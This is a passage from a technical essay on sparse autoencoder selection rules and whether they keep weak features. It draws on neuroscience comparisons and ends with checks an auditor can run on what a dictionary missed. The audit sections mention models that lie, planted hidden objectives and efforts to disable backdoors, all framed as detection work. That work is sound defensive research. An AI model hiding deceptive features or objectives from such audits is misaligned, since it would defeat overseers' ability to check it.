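The type of threshold also affects how much of a weak feature survives. When both units are active, a soft threshold lowers each output by $\lambda/(1 + \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their directions. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a cosine of 0.6, the unit for a weak feature of strength 1 outputs 0.69. With a cosine of −0.6, the reduction would be 1.25, which is more than the feature's strength, so the unit outputs zero. A hard threshold of 0.5 keeps the weak feature at full strength in both cases.

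Explaining away takes time. If the network starts from rest without thresholds and the cosine is 0.6, the absent feature's unit first climbs to about 2.4, and its output takes nearly $6\tau$ to fall below 0.5. At a cosine of 0.9, the slowest part takes four times as long. The subtraction also requires an accurate direction for the strong feature. If that direction is off by 6°, subtracting a strong feature of strength 10 leaves an error of length about 1, as large as the weak feature.

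In *Sparse Code Formation with Linear Inhibition*, Le (2015) avoided the wait by subtracting only once. Le added an inhibitory layer to an autoencoder, with stronger inhibition between units whose activity was more correlated. If the inhibition matched the overlaps exactly, one subtraction would turn the readings of 10.6 and 7 into 6.4 and 0.64, and the readings of 10 and 6 into 6.4 and 0. These values are too small, but the weak feature's value is above zero only when the feature is present. With 1,600 units, the layer raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification test, from 73.96% to 76.02%, but Le didn't look at weak features separately.

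It is less certain that brains do anything like this. *Analysis and applications of the locally competitive algorithm* (2019), a Berkeley thesis, points out that the network lacks much of the anatomy of a real brain. Still, when the network is trained on natural scenes, its units respond in many of the same ways as biological neurons. That is encouraging, but networks that don't explain anything away could produce similar responses.

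### Dividing instead of subtracting

Many recordings from the cortex fit a model based on division. In *divisive normalization*, a neuron's response is its own input divided by the pooled input of a group of neurons:

$$R_i = \frac{D_i^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_j D_j^{\,n}}$$

$D_i$ is the input that drives neuron $i$, the exponent $n$ exaggerates differences between inputs, and the constant $\sigma$ is the input that produces half the maximum response when no other input is present.

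Let $n = 2$ and $\sigma = 10$, and let the inputs be two patterns with contrasts of 10 and 40. The weak pattern alone produces a response of $100/(100 + 100) = 0.5$. Adding the strong pattern reduces this response to $100/(100 + 100 + 1{,}600) = 0.056$, while the strong pattern's response is 0.89. The weak response falls by 89% but stays above zero. Division also keeps the two responses in the ratio of the squared contrasts, 1 to 16. A later brain area could in principle recover the weaker contrast from that ratio, if noise didn't hide it.

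Busse, Wade and Carandini (2009), in *Representation of Concurrent Stimuli by Population Activity in Visual Cortex*, tested this in anaesthetised cats. They placed a 10-by-10 grid of electrodes in the primary visual cortex (V1), then showed the cats striped gratings, alone or superimposed in pairs with different orientations. They described the population's response to a pair as a weighted sum of its responses to the two gratings alone. A weight of 1 means that the other grating made no difference. One experiment gave these weights:

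| Contrast of grating A | Contrast of grating B | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 12% | 6% | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 12% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.92 |

The 12% contrast grating produced a large response when shown alone, but that response practically vanished when the 50% grating was shown with it. Across nine datasets, the population gave both gratings similar weights when their contrasts were similar, and almost ignored the weaker one when their contrasts were very different. The weights changed gradually between these extremes, and a single normalization model accounted for the whole range.

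A weight of 0.02 is above zero, but it leaves only a small signal. If a group of neurons fires 50 times a second for the weak grating alone, the weak grating contributes about one impulse a second when the strong one is also shown. A later area would have to combine many neurons or wait a long time to detect that.

Competition seems milder in mice. *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex* uses an index that is 0 when the response to two gratings together equals the sum of the separate responses, and 0.33 when it equals their average. The median index was 0.15, which corresponds to a response of about 74% of the sum. *Specific excitatory connectivity for feature integration in mouse primary visual cortex* reports that adding a second grating mostly increased responses. The two results may be compatible, because if each grating alone produces a response of 10, 74% of the sum is 14.8,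 which is still more than either response alone.

Different circuits could carry out the computation that the equation describes. *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* supports recurrent amplification, in which feedback between neurons boosts weak inputs more than strong ones. In such a circuit, a weak signal could shrink when other signals are present mainly because it loses this boost.

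### Which neurons share a pool

How much a weak signal is reduced depends on which neurons' responses are in the denominator. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* estimated this from the responses of macaque V1 neurons to natural images, and found that features were normalized mainly by features with a similar orientation. This makes the competition somewhat like the LCA's, since patterns with similar orientations overlap more. But Busse and colleagues also saw strong suppression between gratings at right angles.

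Specialised brain areas can protect a weak signal further. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* found that single cells in such an area could average two objects or respond as if only one were there. The outcome depended on the objects' categories, positions and relative contrast. The paper explains all of this with one formula:

$$R = \frac{A\,w_1 c_1 + B\,w_2 c_2}{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \sigma}$$

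$A$ and $B$ are the cell's responses to each object alone, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the objects' contrasts, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ reflect how strongly the surrounding cells respond to each object. In an area where nearly all cells prefer faces, the weight might be 1 for a face and 0.1 for a house. If the face has a quarter of the house's contrast and $\sigma$ is negligible, the face still gets 71% of the total weight. So a signal that is weak across the cortex as a whole can still be the strongest in an area where most cells prefer it.

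### Faint smells and faint parts of smells

Flies provide a cleaner test because their anatomy lets an experimenter control a neuron's own input separately from the competition it faces. All the receptor neurons with the same odour receptor connect to a single cluster in the fly's brain, where projection neurons pass the signal on. Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010), in *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes*, mixed "private" odours, each of which excites only one type of receptor neuron, with a "public" odour that excites many other types but not that one.

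With a private odour alone, the projection neurons boosted weak inputs, while strong inputs pushed them towards their maximum rate. Adding the public odour suppressed the responses, and drugs that block the inhibitory transmitter GABA prevented this. Dilute private odours lost proportionally more than concentrated ones. The formula that fit best was

$$R = R_{max}\, \frac{x^{1.5}}{x^{1.5} + \sigma^{1.5} + s^{1.5}}$$

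where $x$ is the firing rate of the projection neuron's own receptor neurons and $s$ grows in proportion to the total activity of all receptor neurons. If $s$ equals $\sigma$, an input of $\sigma/4$ loses 47% of its response, while an input of $4\sigma$ loses only 10%. For odours that Olsen and colleagues had not used to build the model, it explained 95% of the variance in one type of projection neuron and 87% in another. A single strongly active receptor type caused little suppression elsewhere. It took activity in many types.

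This system preserves a faint odour on its own better than a faint component of a strong mixture. A faint odour alone excites few receptor neurons, so $s$ stays small and the odour keeps most of its boost. When Olsen and colleagues simulated the responses to 176 odour stimuli, normalization reduced the strongest overall responses and left the weaker ones relatively unchanged. A faint component of a strong mixture does not keep most of its boost, because the rest of the mixture raises $s$. The concern about audits is closer to the mixture case, because it involves a weak feature on a token with many stronger ones.

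### Thresholds that give every neuron a turn

Competition can also fail in the long run, if the same neurons always win. In 1990, Peter Földiák proposed a model in which each unit adjusts its own threshold $t_i$ after every input:

$$\Delta t_i = \gamma\,(y_i - p)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the unit fired and 0 if it didn't, $p$ is the share of inputs on which it should fire, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. With $p = 0.05$, the threshold rises by $0.95\gamma$ each time the unit fires and falls by $0.05\gamma$ each time it doesn't. These changes cancel out when the unit fires on one input in 20. A unit that receives only faint inputs therefore ends up with a low threshold and keeps learning.

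In Földiák's model, units that fire together more often than expected develop stronger inhibition between them, which pushes them to represent different things. Földiák tested the model on images of random horizontal and vertical lines, and each unit came to represent one line. All the lines were equally strong, so the experiment did not test whether the model keeps weak features.

The rule ensures that a unit fires, but not that it fires in response to its feature. If the feature occurs on one input in 1,000 and $p$ is 0.05, the threshold falls until the unit fires 50 times as often as the feature occurs, so nearly all of its firing is on inputs without the feature. Even with a lower threshold, a strong competitor can still inhibit the unit on an input that contains the feature.

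### Attention

The cats in Busse and colleagues' experiments were anaesthetised, so unlike alert animals, they couldn't pay attention to the fainter grating. Robert Desimone and John Duncan argued in 1995 that objects compete for the responses of visual neurons, and that attention works by biasing this competition towards whatever matters for the current task.

John Reynolds and David Heeger added this to the normalization model in 2009 by having attention multiply a neuron's input before the division. Suppose attention doubles the input from the weak pattern in the example with contrasts of 10 and 40. The response to the weak pattern rises to $400/(100 + 400 + 1{,}600) = 0.19$, more than three times its value without attention, and the response to the strong pattern falls from 0.89 to 0.76. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* extends the evidence to people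 attending to one of several objects.

Attention can only help if something directs it. An animal that expects a faint vertical grating can boost the neurons that prefer vertical lines, but without that expectation it has no reason to favour them. Desimone and Duncan also allowed for an automatic bias towards new or conspicuous things. A faint, unexpected signal may be new, but it is unlikely to be conspicuous.

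Some neurons also appear to divide their time between stimuli. *Coordinated multiplexing of information about separate objects in visual cortex* found that some macaque V1 neurons fluctuated between representing one stimulus and the other when two gratings were side by side and formed separate objects, but not when the gratings were superimposed. Taking turns could give a weak signal periods without competition, although the study did not test whether it preserves the signal from the fainter of two stimuli.

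### How far the comparison with dictionaries goes

The closest parallel is in learning, where Földiák's thresholds, the auxiliary loss for dead latents, and the quotas in Makhzani and Frey's second autoencoder all keep units from permanently dropping out of the competition. The threshold rule and the auxiliary loss also have the same problem with very rare features.

The comparison fits selection less closely because TopK ignores overlap. In the example with a cosine of 0.6, TopK with $k = 2$ would keep the weak latent's misleading readings of 7 and 6 if the encoder's rows matched the feature directions.

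A trained encoder can do better, because its rows don't have to match the feature directions. The row $(w_2 - 0.6\,w_1)/0.64$ gives exactly 1 for $w_2$ and 0 for $w_1$ in a single pass. But a fixed matrix can separate at most as many features as the activation has dimensions, and dictionaries usually have many more latents than that. Beyond that limit, what to subtract depends on which features are present. Dorrell notes that encoders based on sparse coding algorithms can close the gap between a standard SAE's code and the ideal one, and some newer dictionaries, such as BeFOND, build on ideas from neural competition. However, absorption can occur even with ideal codes.

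TopK replaces a weak response with zero, whereas division only shrinks it. The training loss of a standard dictionary also has no equivalent of attention.

Brains and dictionaries differ most in what happens to a signal after it loses the competition. Competition in a brain helps produce behaviour, so suppressing a signal also tends to reduce its influence on what the animal does. A dictionary only describes a model from outside. When TopK drops a latent, the model's activation stays the same, and later layers can still use the feature at full strength.

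## Which selection rules keep weak features?

Because the competition happens only inside the dictionary, researchers can change its rules without altering the model. Several newer rules help with features that are rare or overlap with others. There is much less evidence about features that are weak when present, because most tests use features of similar strength.

### What each rule compares

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU select latents by the size of their scores. Matching pursuit instead picks latents one at a time, by how well each matches what the earlier picks left unexplained. Iterative inference adjusts all the latents together until they account for the input. Quota rules compare a latent's score only with its own scores on other inputs. Makhzani and Frey used a quota in their second autoencoder, and Kola Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAEs (2024) apply the idea to language models. The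 gradient-based SAEs in *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo and colleagues, 2024) also take into account how much a latent affects the model's output.

| Rule | What decides the winner | When a weak feature survives |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rank on this input | Fewer than $k$ latents score higher |
| BatchTopK | Rank across a batch | Its score beats the batch's cutoff |
| JumpReLU | A threshold for each latent | Its score exceeds its own threshold |
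| Matching pursuit | Match with the unexplained remainder | Selection continues until only weak features remain |
| Iterative inference | Evidence left after subtracting other latents' contributions | It stands out from the noise |
| Quota per latent | Rank among the latent's own scores | This input is among the latent's strongest |
| Gradient-based | Score combined with effect on the output | The output is sensitive to it |

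### Quotas and gradients

Under a quota, a small coefficient doesn't put a feature at a disadvantage, because shrinking all of a latent's scores to a tenth of their size wouldn't change which inputs are its strongest. In the invented model from the first section, TopK with $k = 10$ drops the weak feature on 54% of the tokens where it occurs. With a perfect dictionary and a quota of half of all tokens, the feature's latent would keep all the tokens where the feature occurs.

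The quota is hard to set. If it is 5%, each latent keeps 50 scores in a batch of 1,000 tokens. The weak feature occurs on about 500 of those tokens, so its latent misses 90% of them. A latent for a very rare feature would activate mostly on tokens where the feature is absent, as happens with Földiák's thresholds. In a real dictionary, interference also limits the method, because it doesn't shrink when the feature is weaker.

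A small quota can still be useful during training. Hadi Vafaii, Tejas Rao and colleagues tested one called MinFire in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. Each latent keeps its strongest positive score in the batch, and BatchTopK then fills the remaining places. MinFire, a higher L0 and a new learning-rate schedule together raised a BatchTopK dictionary's F1 on rare synthetic features from 0.30 to 0.59. But with 16,384 latents, batches of 1,024 inputs and an L0 of 45, the reserved places can take up 36% of all places in a batch. The rarest features are absent from about 60% of batches that size, so many of the reserved activations must be false. The team turned MinFire off for the last tenth of training.

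Unlike quotas, gradient-based selection estimates how much each feature affects an output. If $g$ is the gradient of that output with respect to the activation, removing latent $i$ changes the output by about $z_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$. In the worked example with coefficients 9, 7, 5, 4 and 1, the five features contribute 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 2 and 12 to the output. Ranking by contribution with $k = 4$ keeps the weak feature and drops the one with coefficient 4. The output is then 22.5, closer to the true value of 24.5 than TopK's 12.5, but the reconstruction captures 90.7% of the squared norm instead of 99.4%.

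This is the only rule in the table that selects features for their relevance to a decision, but its results depend on the choice of output. The gradient of the next token's probability could be tiny for a feature that shapes a decision several sentences later. A gradient also measures only the effect of small changes, so on an activation plateau it can be close to zero even if removing the feature entirely would move the activation off the plateau.

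### Selecting by what remains

Matching pursuit begins with the whole activation as its residual $r_0$. At each step it selects the latent whose direction best matches the residual, then subtracts that part:

$$i_t = \arg\max_i\; d_i \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_{i_t} \cdot r_t)\, d_{i_t}$$

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an SAE around this rule in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. In the earlier worked example, a latent for an absent feature scored 1.8 because it overlapped with the strongest feature, so it outranked the weak feature, which scored 1. Matching pursuit avoids this by subtracting the strongest feature first, which reduces the absent feature's score to zero. The weak feature is then its fifth pick. With only four picks it would still miss the weak feature, because it always picks the latent that scores highest on what remains.

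*SynthSAEBench* is a larger test that generates activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among the features and about 34 present at a time. It recommends a dictionary with only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that dictionaries for language models also have fewer latents than there are features. Of the five kinds of dictionary tested, matching pursuit explained the most variance but was poor at recovering the features' directions and detecting when they were present. When the same features were packed into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more variance but recovered the features less well, apparently because it was fitting the interference between them.

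Matryoshka was the best detector among the dictionaries, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained on the activations. It is a BatchTopK dictionary with a different loss, which sums the errors from reconstructing the activation with the first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. This encourages the early latents to represent general features. But a small group of latents reduces its error most by representing high-variance features, so weak features are probably represented only by the last group of latents.

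Matching pursuit had similar trouble on a language model. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained dictionaries with about 32,000 latents on 300 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations. According to Vafaii and colleagues, these dictionaries reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs, but their latents were worse at detecting concepts and training took much longer. Chanin recommended against them as a first choice for practical work.

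Weak features may suffer most from this overfitting, because matching pursuit reaches them last, after errors from the earlier subtractions have built up.

Matching pursuit does much better when the dictionary is wide enough. Vafaii and colleagues gave each dictionary 16,384 latents, one for every feature in the benchmark. Matching pursuit then detected the rarest quarter of features with an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.30 for the standard BatchTopK dictionary. But if language models have more features than any dictionary has latents, the narrow test is more relevant to them.

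*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses matching pursuit but builds its dictionary differently, by repeatedly adding the training activations that the current dictionary reconstructs worst. A rare but strong feature could be added the first time it appears. A weak feature leaves only a small residual, so on its own it would be among the last added.

Another approach stops near-duplicates from taking several places in the selection. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) studies dictionaries whose units are small blocks of directions, which suit features that occupy more than one dimension. Its Tournament TopK rule goes through the blocks from largest to smallest and skips any that overlaps too much with one already accepted. On synthetic data with 128 features, the share recovered well rose from 0.77 to 0.90. The rule could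 leave more places for weak features, but it would also skip a real weak feature that overlaps too much with a strong one.

Jerpelea and Ananthram also show that correcting for block size can favor small blocks too much. When they mixed blocks of one, two and three directions, the largest blocks tended to have the highest norms and were often selected. Dividing each norm by its expected value caused the smallest blocks to be selected too often. AbsTopK, which Zhu and colleagues propose, has a similar drawback. It ranks scores by absolute value, which allows strong negative scores to be selected but gives weak positive ones more competitors.

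### How BeFOND decides what is present

BeFOND, the method that Vafaii and colleagues introduce, has no encoder. Each of its latents is either on or off, and the length of a latent's direction represents the feature's strength. For each input, BeFOND estimates the probability $r_i$ that latent $i$ is on. It works with the log-odds $u_i = \ln\bigl(r_i/(1-r_i)\bigr)$, which start at a prior value $u_i^0$ and change together over several steps. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, the rule is

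$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = d_i \cdot x \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d_i \rVert^2 \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, r_j \;-\; \beta\,(u_i - u_i^0)$$

The first term measures how well the input matches the latent's direction, and the second is a fixed penalty for switching the latent on. The third is the lateral interaction, which subtracts what the other latents already explain, much as the locally competitive algorithm does. The last term pulls the estimate towards the prior with strength $\beta$.

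Suppose a feature of strength $a$ overlaps with no others, the prior stays fixed and $\beta = 1$. When the feature is present, its log-odds settle on average at $a^2/2$ above the prior. A feature that occurs on 1% of inputs has prior log-odds of −4.6, so BeFOND typically assigns it a probability above 50% only if $a$ exceeds about 3. For a feature that occurs on half of all inputs, even a strength of 1 gives an average log-odds of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 62%.

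Strong features don't affect this calculation if their directions are at right angles to the weak feature's, whereas under TopK they could push the weak feature out of the selection. BeFOND can still miss a feature that is both weak and rare, because one noisy input provides too little evidence for it, but in this simple case its estimate is exactly the one that follows from probability theory. The actual implementation repeatedly replaces the prior with the latest estimate, so its cutoffs shift as it runs.

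### Why one pass can't be exact

Vafaii and colleagues prove that a standard encoder can't calculate these probabilities exactly when features overlap. They assume that each activation is a sum of on/off features plus Gaussian noise. With two features, the log-odds of the first increase fastest when the input moves in the direction

$$d_1 + \bigl[\sigma(a_2 - d_1 \cdot d_2) - \sigma(a_2)\bigr]\, d_2$$

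where $a_2$ is the log-odds of the second feature if the first is absent, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. The bracket is the difference between the second feature's probability when the first is present and when it is absent. That difference varies with the input, so the direction varies too. A standard encoder multiplies the input by one fixed row for each latent, so the latent's value can change only along that row, whatever function comes afterwards.

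The proof extends to any number of features, as long as the feature in question overlaps with another but isn't parallel to it. It covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK, where whether a latent is active depends on all the other latents' scores.

In the paper's version of the wet-grass example, where rain also wets the roof, BeFOND's errors are smaller than those of the best one-pass encoder. When the roof changes from uninformative to wet, the exact probability of the sprinkler falls from 0.29 to 0.03. BeFOND's estimate falls from 0.23 to 0.02, while the one-pass encoder's falls only from 0.14 to 0.06.

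Vafaii and colleagues tested the lateral interactions by removing them and training dictionaries with 4,096 latents on *SynthSAEBench* data. They measured the average cosine between each latent's direction and the true feature matched to it. When the features were packed into 256 dimensions, the average was 0.28 without the interactions and 0.69 with those that suppress overlapping latents. With only the interactions that excite other latents, almost every latent turned on and the average stayed at 0.28. These results come from one random seed, but the difference is large.

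### Equal learning rates for rare features

BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns. In ordinary training, a feature that occurs on few inputs contributes little to the average gradient, so its direction improves slowly. If $D$ contains the current directions and $D^*$ the best ones for the current batch, the two learning rules are

$$\text{ordinary:}\;\; \frac{dD}{dt} = -\eta\,(D - D^*)\,E, \qquad \text{BeFOND:}\;\; \frac{dD}{dt} = -\eta\,(D - D^*)$$

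The matrix $E$ records how often each pair of latents is active together, and its diagonal gives each latent's frequency. The most common feature in *SynthSAEBench* occurs on 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%. At these frequencies, the slowest direction takes at least 800 times as long as the fastest to make the same proportional improvement. Most SAEs use the Adam optimiser, which narrows the gap, but a similar calculation shows that the slowest direction still takes at least 28 times as long. BeFOND divides out $E$, so all directions improve at the same rate.

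The theorem holds the estimated probabilities fixed during each update and requires the prior's version of $E$ to match the one inferred from the data. It therefore assumes that inference has already worked. If BeFOND rarely detects a weak feature, a faster learning rate can't make up for the missed detections.

The table shows F1 on the rarest quarter of features, with one latent available per feature. The last column gives F1 for recipes that Vafaii and colleagues changed to prevent dead latents.

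| Dictionary | Standard recipe | Changed recipe |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.187 | 0.729 |
| BatchTopK | 0.298 | 0.585 |
| Matryoshka | 0.405 | 0.846 |
| L1 | 0.524 | – |
| Matching pursuit | 0.824 | – |
| BeFOND | 0.952 | – |

BeFOND ranks first with both the original and the changed training recipes, but the choice of selection rule looks less important with the changed ones. JumpReLU rose from last place to well above BatchTopK after its dead latents fell from about 8,100 to 367. Much of the original difference therefore came from training problems rather than from how the rules treat a feature that already has a latent. The changed recipes also use different L0 values, and each ran with only one seed.

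The rarest features in *SynthSAEBench* are on average only 20% weaker than the most common ones, with a strength of 4.0 compared with 5.0. BeFOND's F1 of 0.95 on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that it would find a feature with a fifth of the usual strength.

### Results on Gemma

Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND on 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B. They evaluated it with RAVEL, which tests whether changing a few latents can alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without altering its other attributes. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND scored 0.827, and BatchTopK, the best of the ordinary dictionaries trained on the same data, scored 0.748. When a classifier could use only one latent for each of 113 concepts, it was right 78.9% of the time with BeFOND and 77.4% with Matryoshka. With five latents, BeFOND's advantage almost disappeared, with 81.7%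 accuracy compared to 81.4% for BatchTopK.

The improvement is substantial on RAVEL but small in concept detection. The single-latent test is the more relevant of the two detection tests for an auditor who reads latents one by one, but its result doesn't show whether the extra correct answers involved weak features.

BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK to train on the same number of tokens, but it needs far fewer. It matched a public Gemma Scope dictionary on single-latent detection after about 6 million tokens, whereas that dictionary was trained on 8 billion. An auditor would also have to run several steps of inference on every token, because BeFOND has no encoder to compute latent activations in one pass.

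### Better inference on the same dictionary

Two other studies from 2026, both cited by Vafaii and colleagues, suggest that better inference is not enough. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced an SAE's encoder with iterative inference but kept its dictionary. This did not close the gap in recovering features, so they concluded that the learned dictionary was the bottleneck. Sun, Wang and Hu found that extra inference steps on BatchTopK dictionaries improved reconstruction but barely changed how well the latents detected concepts.

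One of BeFOND's baselines is further evidence that iterative inference doesn't guarantee a better dictionary. This baseline used iterative inference but learned its dictionary with Adam, and at the largest width it scored 0.685 on RAVEL, below BatchTopK. The two methods also differ in other ways.

An auditor who runs a more careful algorithm over an existing public dictionary will therefore probably not find many features that the dictionary never learned. The algorithm could still help with a feature that has an accurate latent that wasn't selected. These studies measured overall recovery and didn't look at such cases separately.

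### Rescaling the activations and choosing the text

Vafaii and colleagues whitened the Gemma activations for every dictionary they trained, so whitening alone can't explain BeFOND's lead over BatchTopK. Whitening equalises variance, but whether this helps a weak feature depends on why the feature's variance is low.

Suppose a direction contains a single on/off feature with coefficient $a$, present on a fraction $p$ of tokens. Its standard deviation is $a\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so after whitening its coefficient is

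$$\frac{a}{a\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The original strength cancels out, so a feature's coefficient after whitening depends only on its frequency. In the invented model, the ordinary features end up with a coefficient of about 10 and the weak, common one with 2, still a fifth as strong. A feature with coefficient 6 on one token in 100,000 would rise to about 316. Whitening can therefore help rare features a great deal but do nothing for a weak, common one. It also amplifies noise in directions where the model stores nothing useful.

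Specialised dictionaries change the training text rather than the selection rule. *Domain specific SAEs* points out that ordinary SAE training doesn't target safety-relevant features, since researchers train on general web text and then check whether useful features appeared. The post compares three ways of extracting the features of a chosen domain. If a feature occurs on one token in 100,000 of ordinary text and one in 1,000 of the selected text, training on the selected text provides 100 times as many examples of it per token.

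This should help with rare features, but it doesn't make a weak feature stronger on the tokens where it occurs. The selected text also needs variety. If every training example were deceptive and the deception feature were always on at the same strength, the dictionary's learned offset could account for it, leaving nothing for a latent to represent. Including honest text on the same subjects would prevent this, and would also make it harder for those subjects' latents to absorb the feature.

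### The cost of keeping small values

An auditor could raise L0 or lower the thresholds to keep more weak features. In *SynthSAEBench*, a higher L0 let latents detect more occurrences of their features, but more of their activations were false. For rare features, even a low error rate can make false activations far outnumber real occurrences. If a feature occurs on one token in 100,000 and its latent is wrongly active on one in 1,000, there are about 100 false activations for every real occurrence.

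Latents also tend to be harder to interpret when more of them are active at once, at least in vision models. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) scored each latent by the similarity of the images that activate it. In TopK dictionaries for one image classifier, the average score fell from 0.346 at $k = 32$ to 0.155 at $k = 128$. For CLIP, a model that links images with text, it fell only from 0.498 to 0.424.

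Adding a training penalty on the scores that lose selection raised the readability score from 0.346 to 0.474 in the image classifier at $k = 32$ and left reconstruction quality almost unchanged. Much of what TopK discards may therefore be clutter. But the penalty pushes every losing score towards zero, including those from weak features. After such training, an auditor looking for deception among the scores just below the cutoff would find less there.

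Language-model dictionaries show the opposite trend on detection tests. Among the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 latents that Vafaii and colleagues evaluated, the accuracy of the best single latent rose from 73.4% at an L0 of 22 to 77.3% at an L0 of 445. Single latents therefore detect concepts best in the densest codes, which also give an auditor 20 times as many latents to read on each token.

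### An experiment on feature strength

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of strength. A direct test would train dictionaries with each rule on identical data, at the same width and L0, and vary the features' strength. The closest experiment, in an appendix to *SynthSAEBench*, varied how much each feature's strength changes from one occurrence to the next. The standard deviation ranged from 0.5 to 10, with an average strength of 4 to 5 before the benchmark set negative values to zero. As the standard deviation grew large, all five kinds of dictionary became worse at detecting features. Surprisingly, L1 dictionaries recovered the features' directions best, and the paper has no explanation for this.

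That experiment gives every feature the same spread of strengths, so it doesn't show what happens to a feature that is consistently weaker than its competitors. It also makes some detections impossible. At a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the sampled strengths are negative and become zero. The benchmark still counts those features as present, although they add nothing to the activation, so part of the decline in F1 may not be caused by the dictionaries.

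Researchers could run the more direct version with the same software, which lets them set each feature's average strength. They could randomly assign strengths such as 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, independently of how often a feature occurs and where it sits in the hierarchy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) already has most of what else this experiment needs. It trained five kinds of dictionary at seven L0 levels on *SynthSAEBench* data, all with 4,096 latents, and included a perfect dictionary and several deliberately damaged ones as controls. Researchers would have to add a quota rule and a gradient-based rule. The gradient-based rule would need a simulated output that depends heavily on some of the weak features.

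For each level of strength, the experiment should measure three things: whether any latent points in the feature's direction, how well that latent's score detects the feature before selection, and how well it does so after selection. The first two need separate measurements because a latent can detect a feature well without having the right direction. For example, in the discussion of *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a reader noticed that the improved dictionaries detected *SynthSAEBench* features very well although their latents' directions were still quite far off.

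As in the proposed test on labelled lies, if a weak feature is harder to detect after selection than before, that would suggest competition is suppressing it. Under TopK, the drop in detection should also grow with the number of stronger features on the same input. This effect should be much smaller in a JumpReLU dictionary.

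## How can an auditor detect what a dictionary missed?

An auditor can't set the strengths of a real model's features, as researchers can with synthetic data, and usually has to use a dictionary somebody else trained. Several checks can still show where that dictionary is unreliable. The table lists them roughly from least to most demanding.

| Check | Work involved | What it can reveal | What it misses |
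|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the reconstruction | A second run of each input | Lost or unlearned features that change the output | Mixed and mislabelled features |
| Look for pairs of latents that shouldn't coexist | Statistics on the latents' values | Text that the dictionary doesn't suit | Features without a latent |
| Train a second dictionary on the residual | A small training run | Lost and unlearned features | Fully absorbed features |
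| Add known signals and repeat the audit | Hundreds of trial audits | How strong a signal has to be | Signals unlike the added ones |
| Use a different kind of tool | Building or adopting the tool | Features of any kind that the dictionary missed | Whatever both tools miss |

With labelled examples of a behaviour, an auditor can also compare the four kinds of probe described earlier.

### Running the model on the reconstruction

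The simplest check is to replace the activations at the dictionary's layer with their reconstructions and let the model continue. If the model lied before and now tells the truth, the reconstructions may have left out something the lie depended on.

To measure how replacing a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction affects the model, researchers usually run it on ordinary text and compute the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities with and without the replacement. The divergence is zero if nothing changes. The size of the reconstruction error is a poor guide to this effect. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one dictionary jointly on four language models. The reconstruction missed 53% of the variance for Qwen2.5-7B and 38% for OLMo-2-7B, but the KL divergence was higher for OLMo-2-7B, at 0.44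 compared with about 0.18.

Averages on ordinary text are also a poor guide to missing features. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in a forum comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq also pointed out that an SAE could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still raise the average loss by only a fraction of a unit.

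A rare failure barely changes such an average. If the KL divergence is 0.2 on ordinary tokens and 2 on the one token in 10,000 where a model selects a deceptive answer, the average over all tokens is 0.20018. The check is therefore only useful on inputs that matter for the audit, such as prompts that have produced deceptive answers and similar prompts that produced honest ones.

The replacement has to continue while the model writes its reply. Wu and Che planted hidden objectives in models and could switch them off by intervening on every generated token, but intervening on the prompt alone had no effect, even at four times the strength. The auditor also has to read the replies, because multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. Harabor, Ye and colleagues found this in *Ghost Hunt*, where they tried to disable backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' activations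 in chosen directions.

The auditor also needs a control, because any large disturbance might stop a model from lying. The auditor could add random noise of the same length as the residual to the original activations. If the model still lies with the noise but not with the reconstruction, the dictionary probably lost something specific. If the model lies in both cases, the reconstruction retains enough of the signal, although it may be in a latent with an unrelated label.

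### Checking whether the dictionary suits the text

As the section on absorption explains, an optimal L1 dictionary never has a "labrador" latent that is active only when a separate "dog" latent is also active. Dorrell uses this as a test, which takes little compute. If such pairs of latents appear on new text, the dictionary is not optimal for that text.

Take two latents, A and B, whose directions are at an angle $\theta$. Let $\mu$ be B's average value over all tokens, including those where it is zero, and let $m$ and $M$ be its smallest and largest values on tokens where A is inactive. For a B that is zero on at least one token, Dorrell's condition reduces to

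$$1 - \frac{M}{\mu} \;\le\; \cos\theta \;\le\; 1 - \frac{m}{\mu}$$

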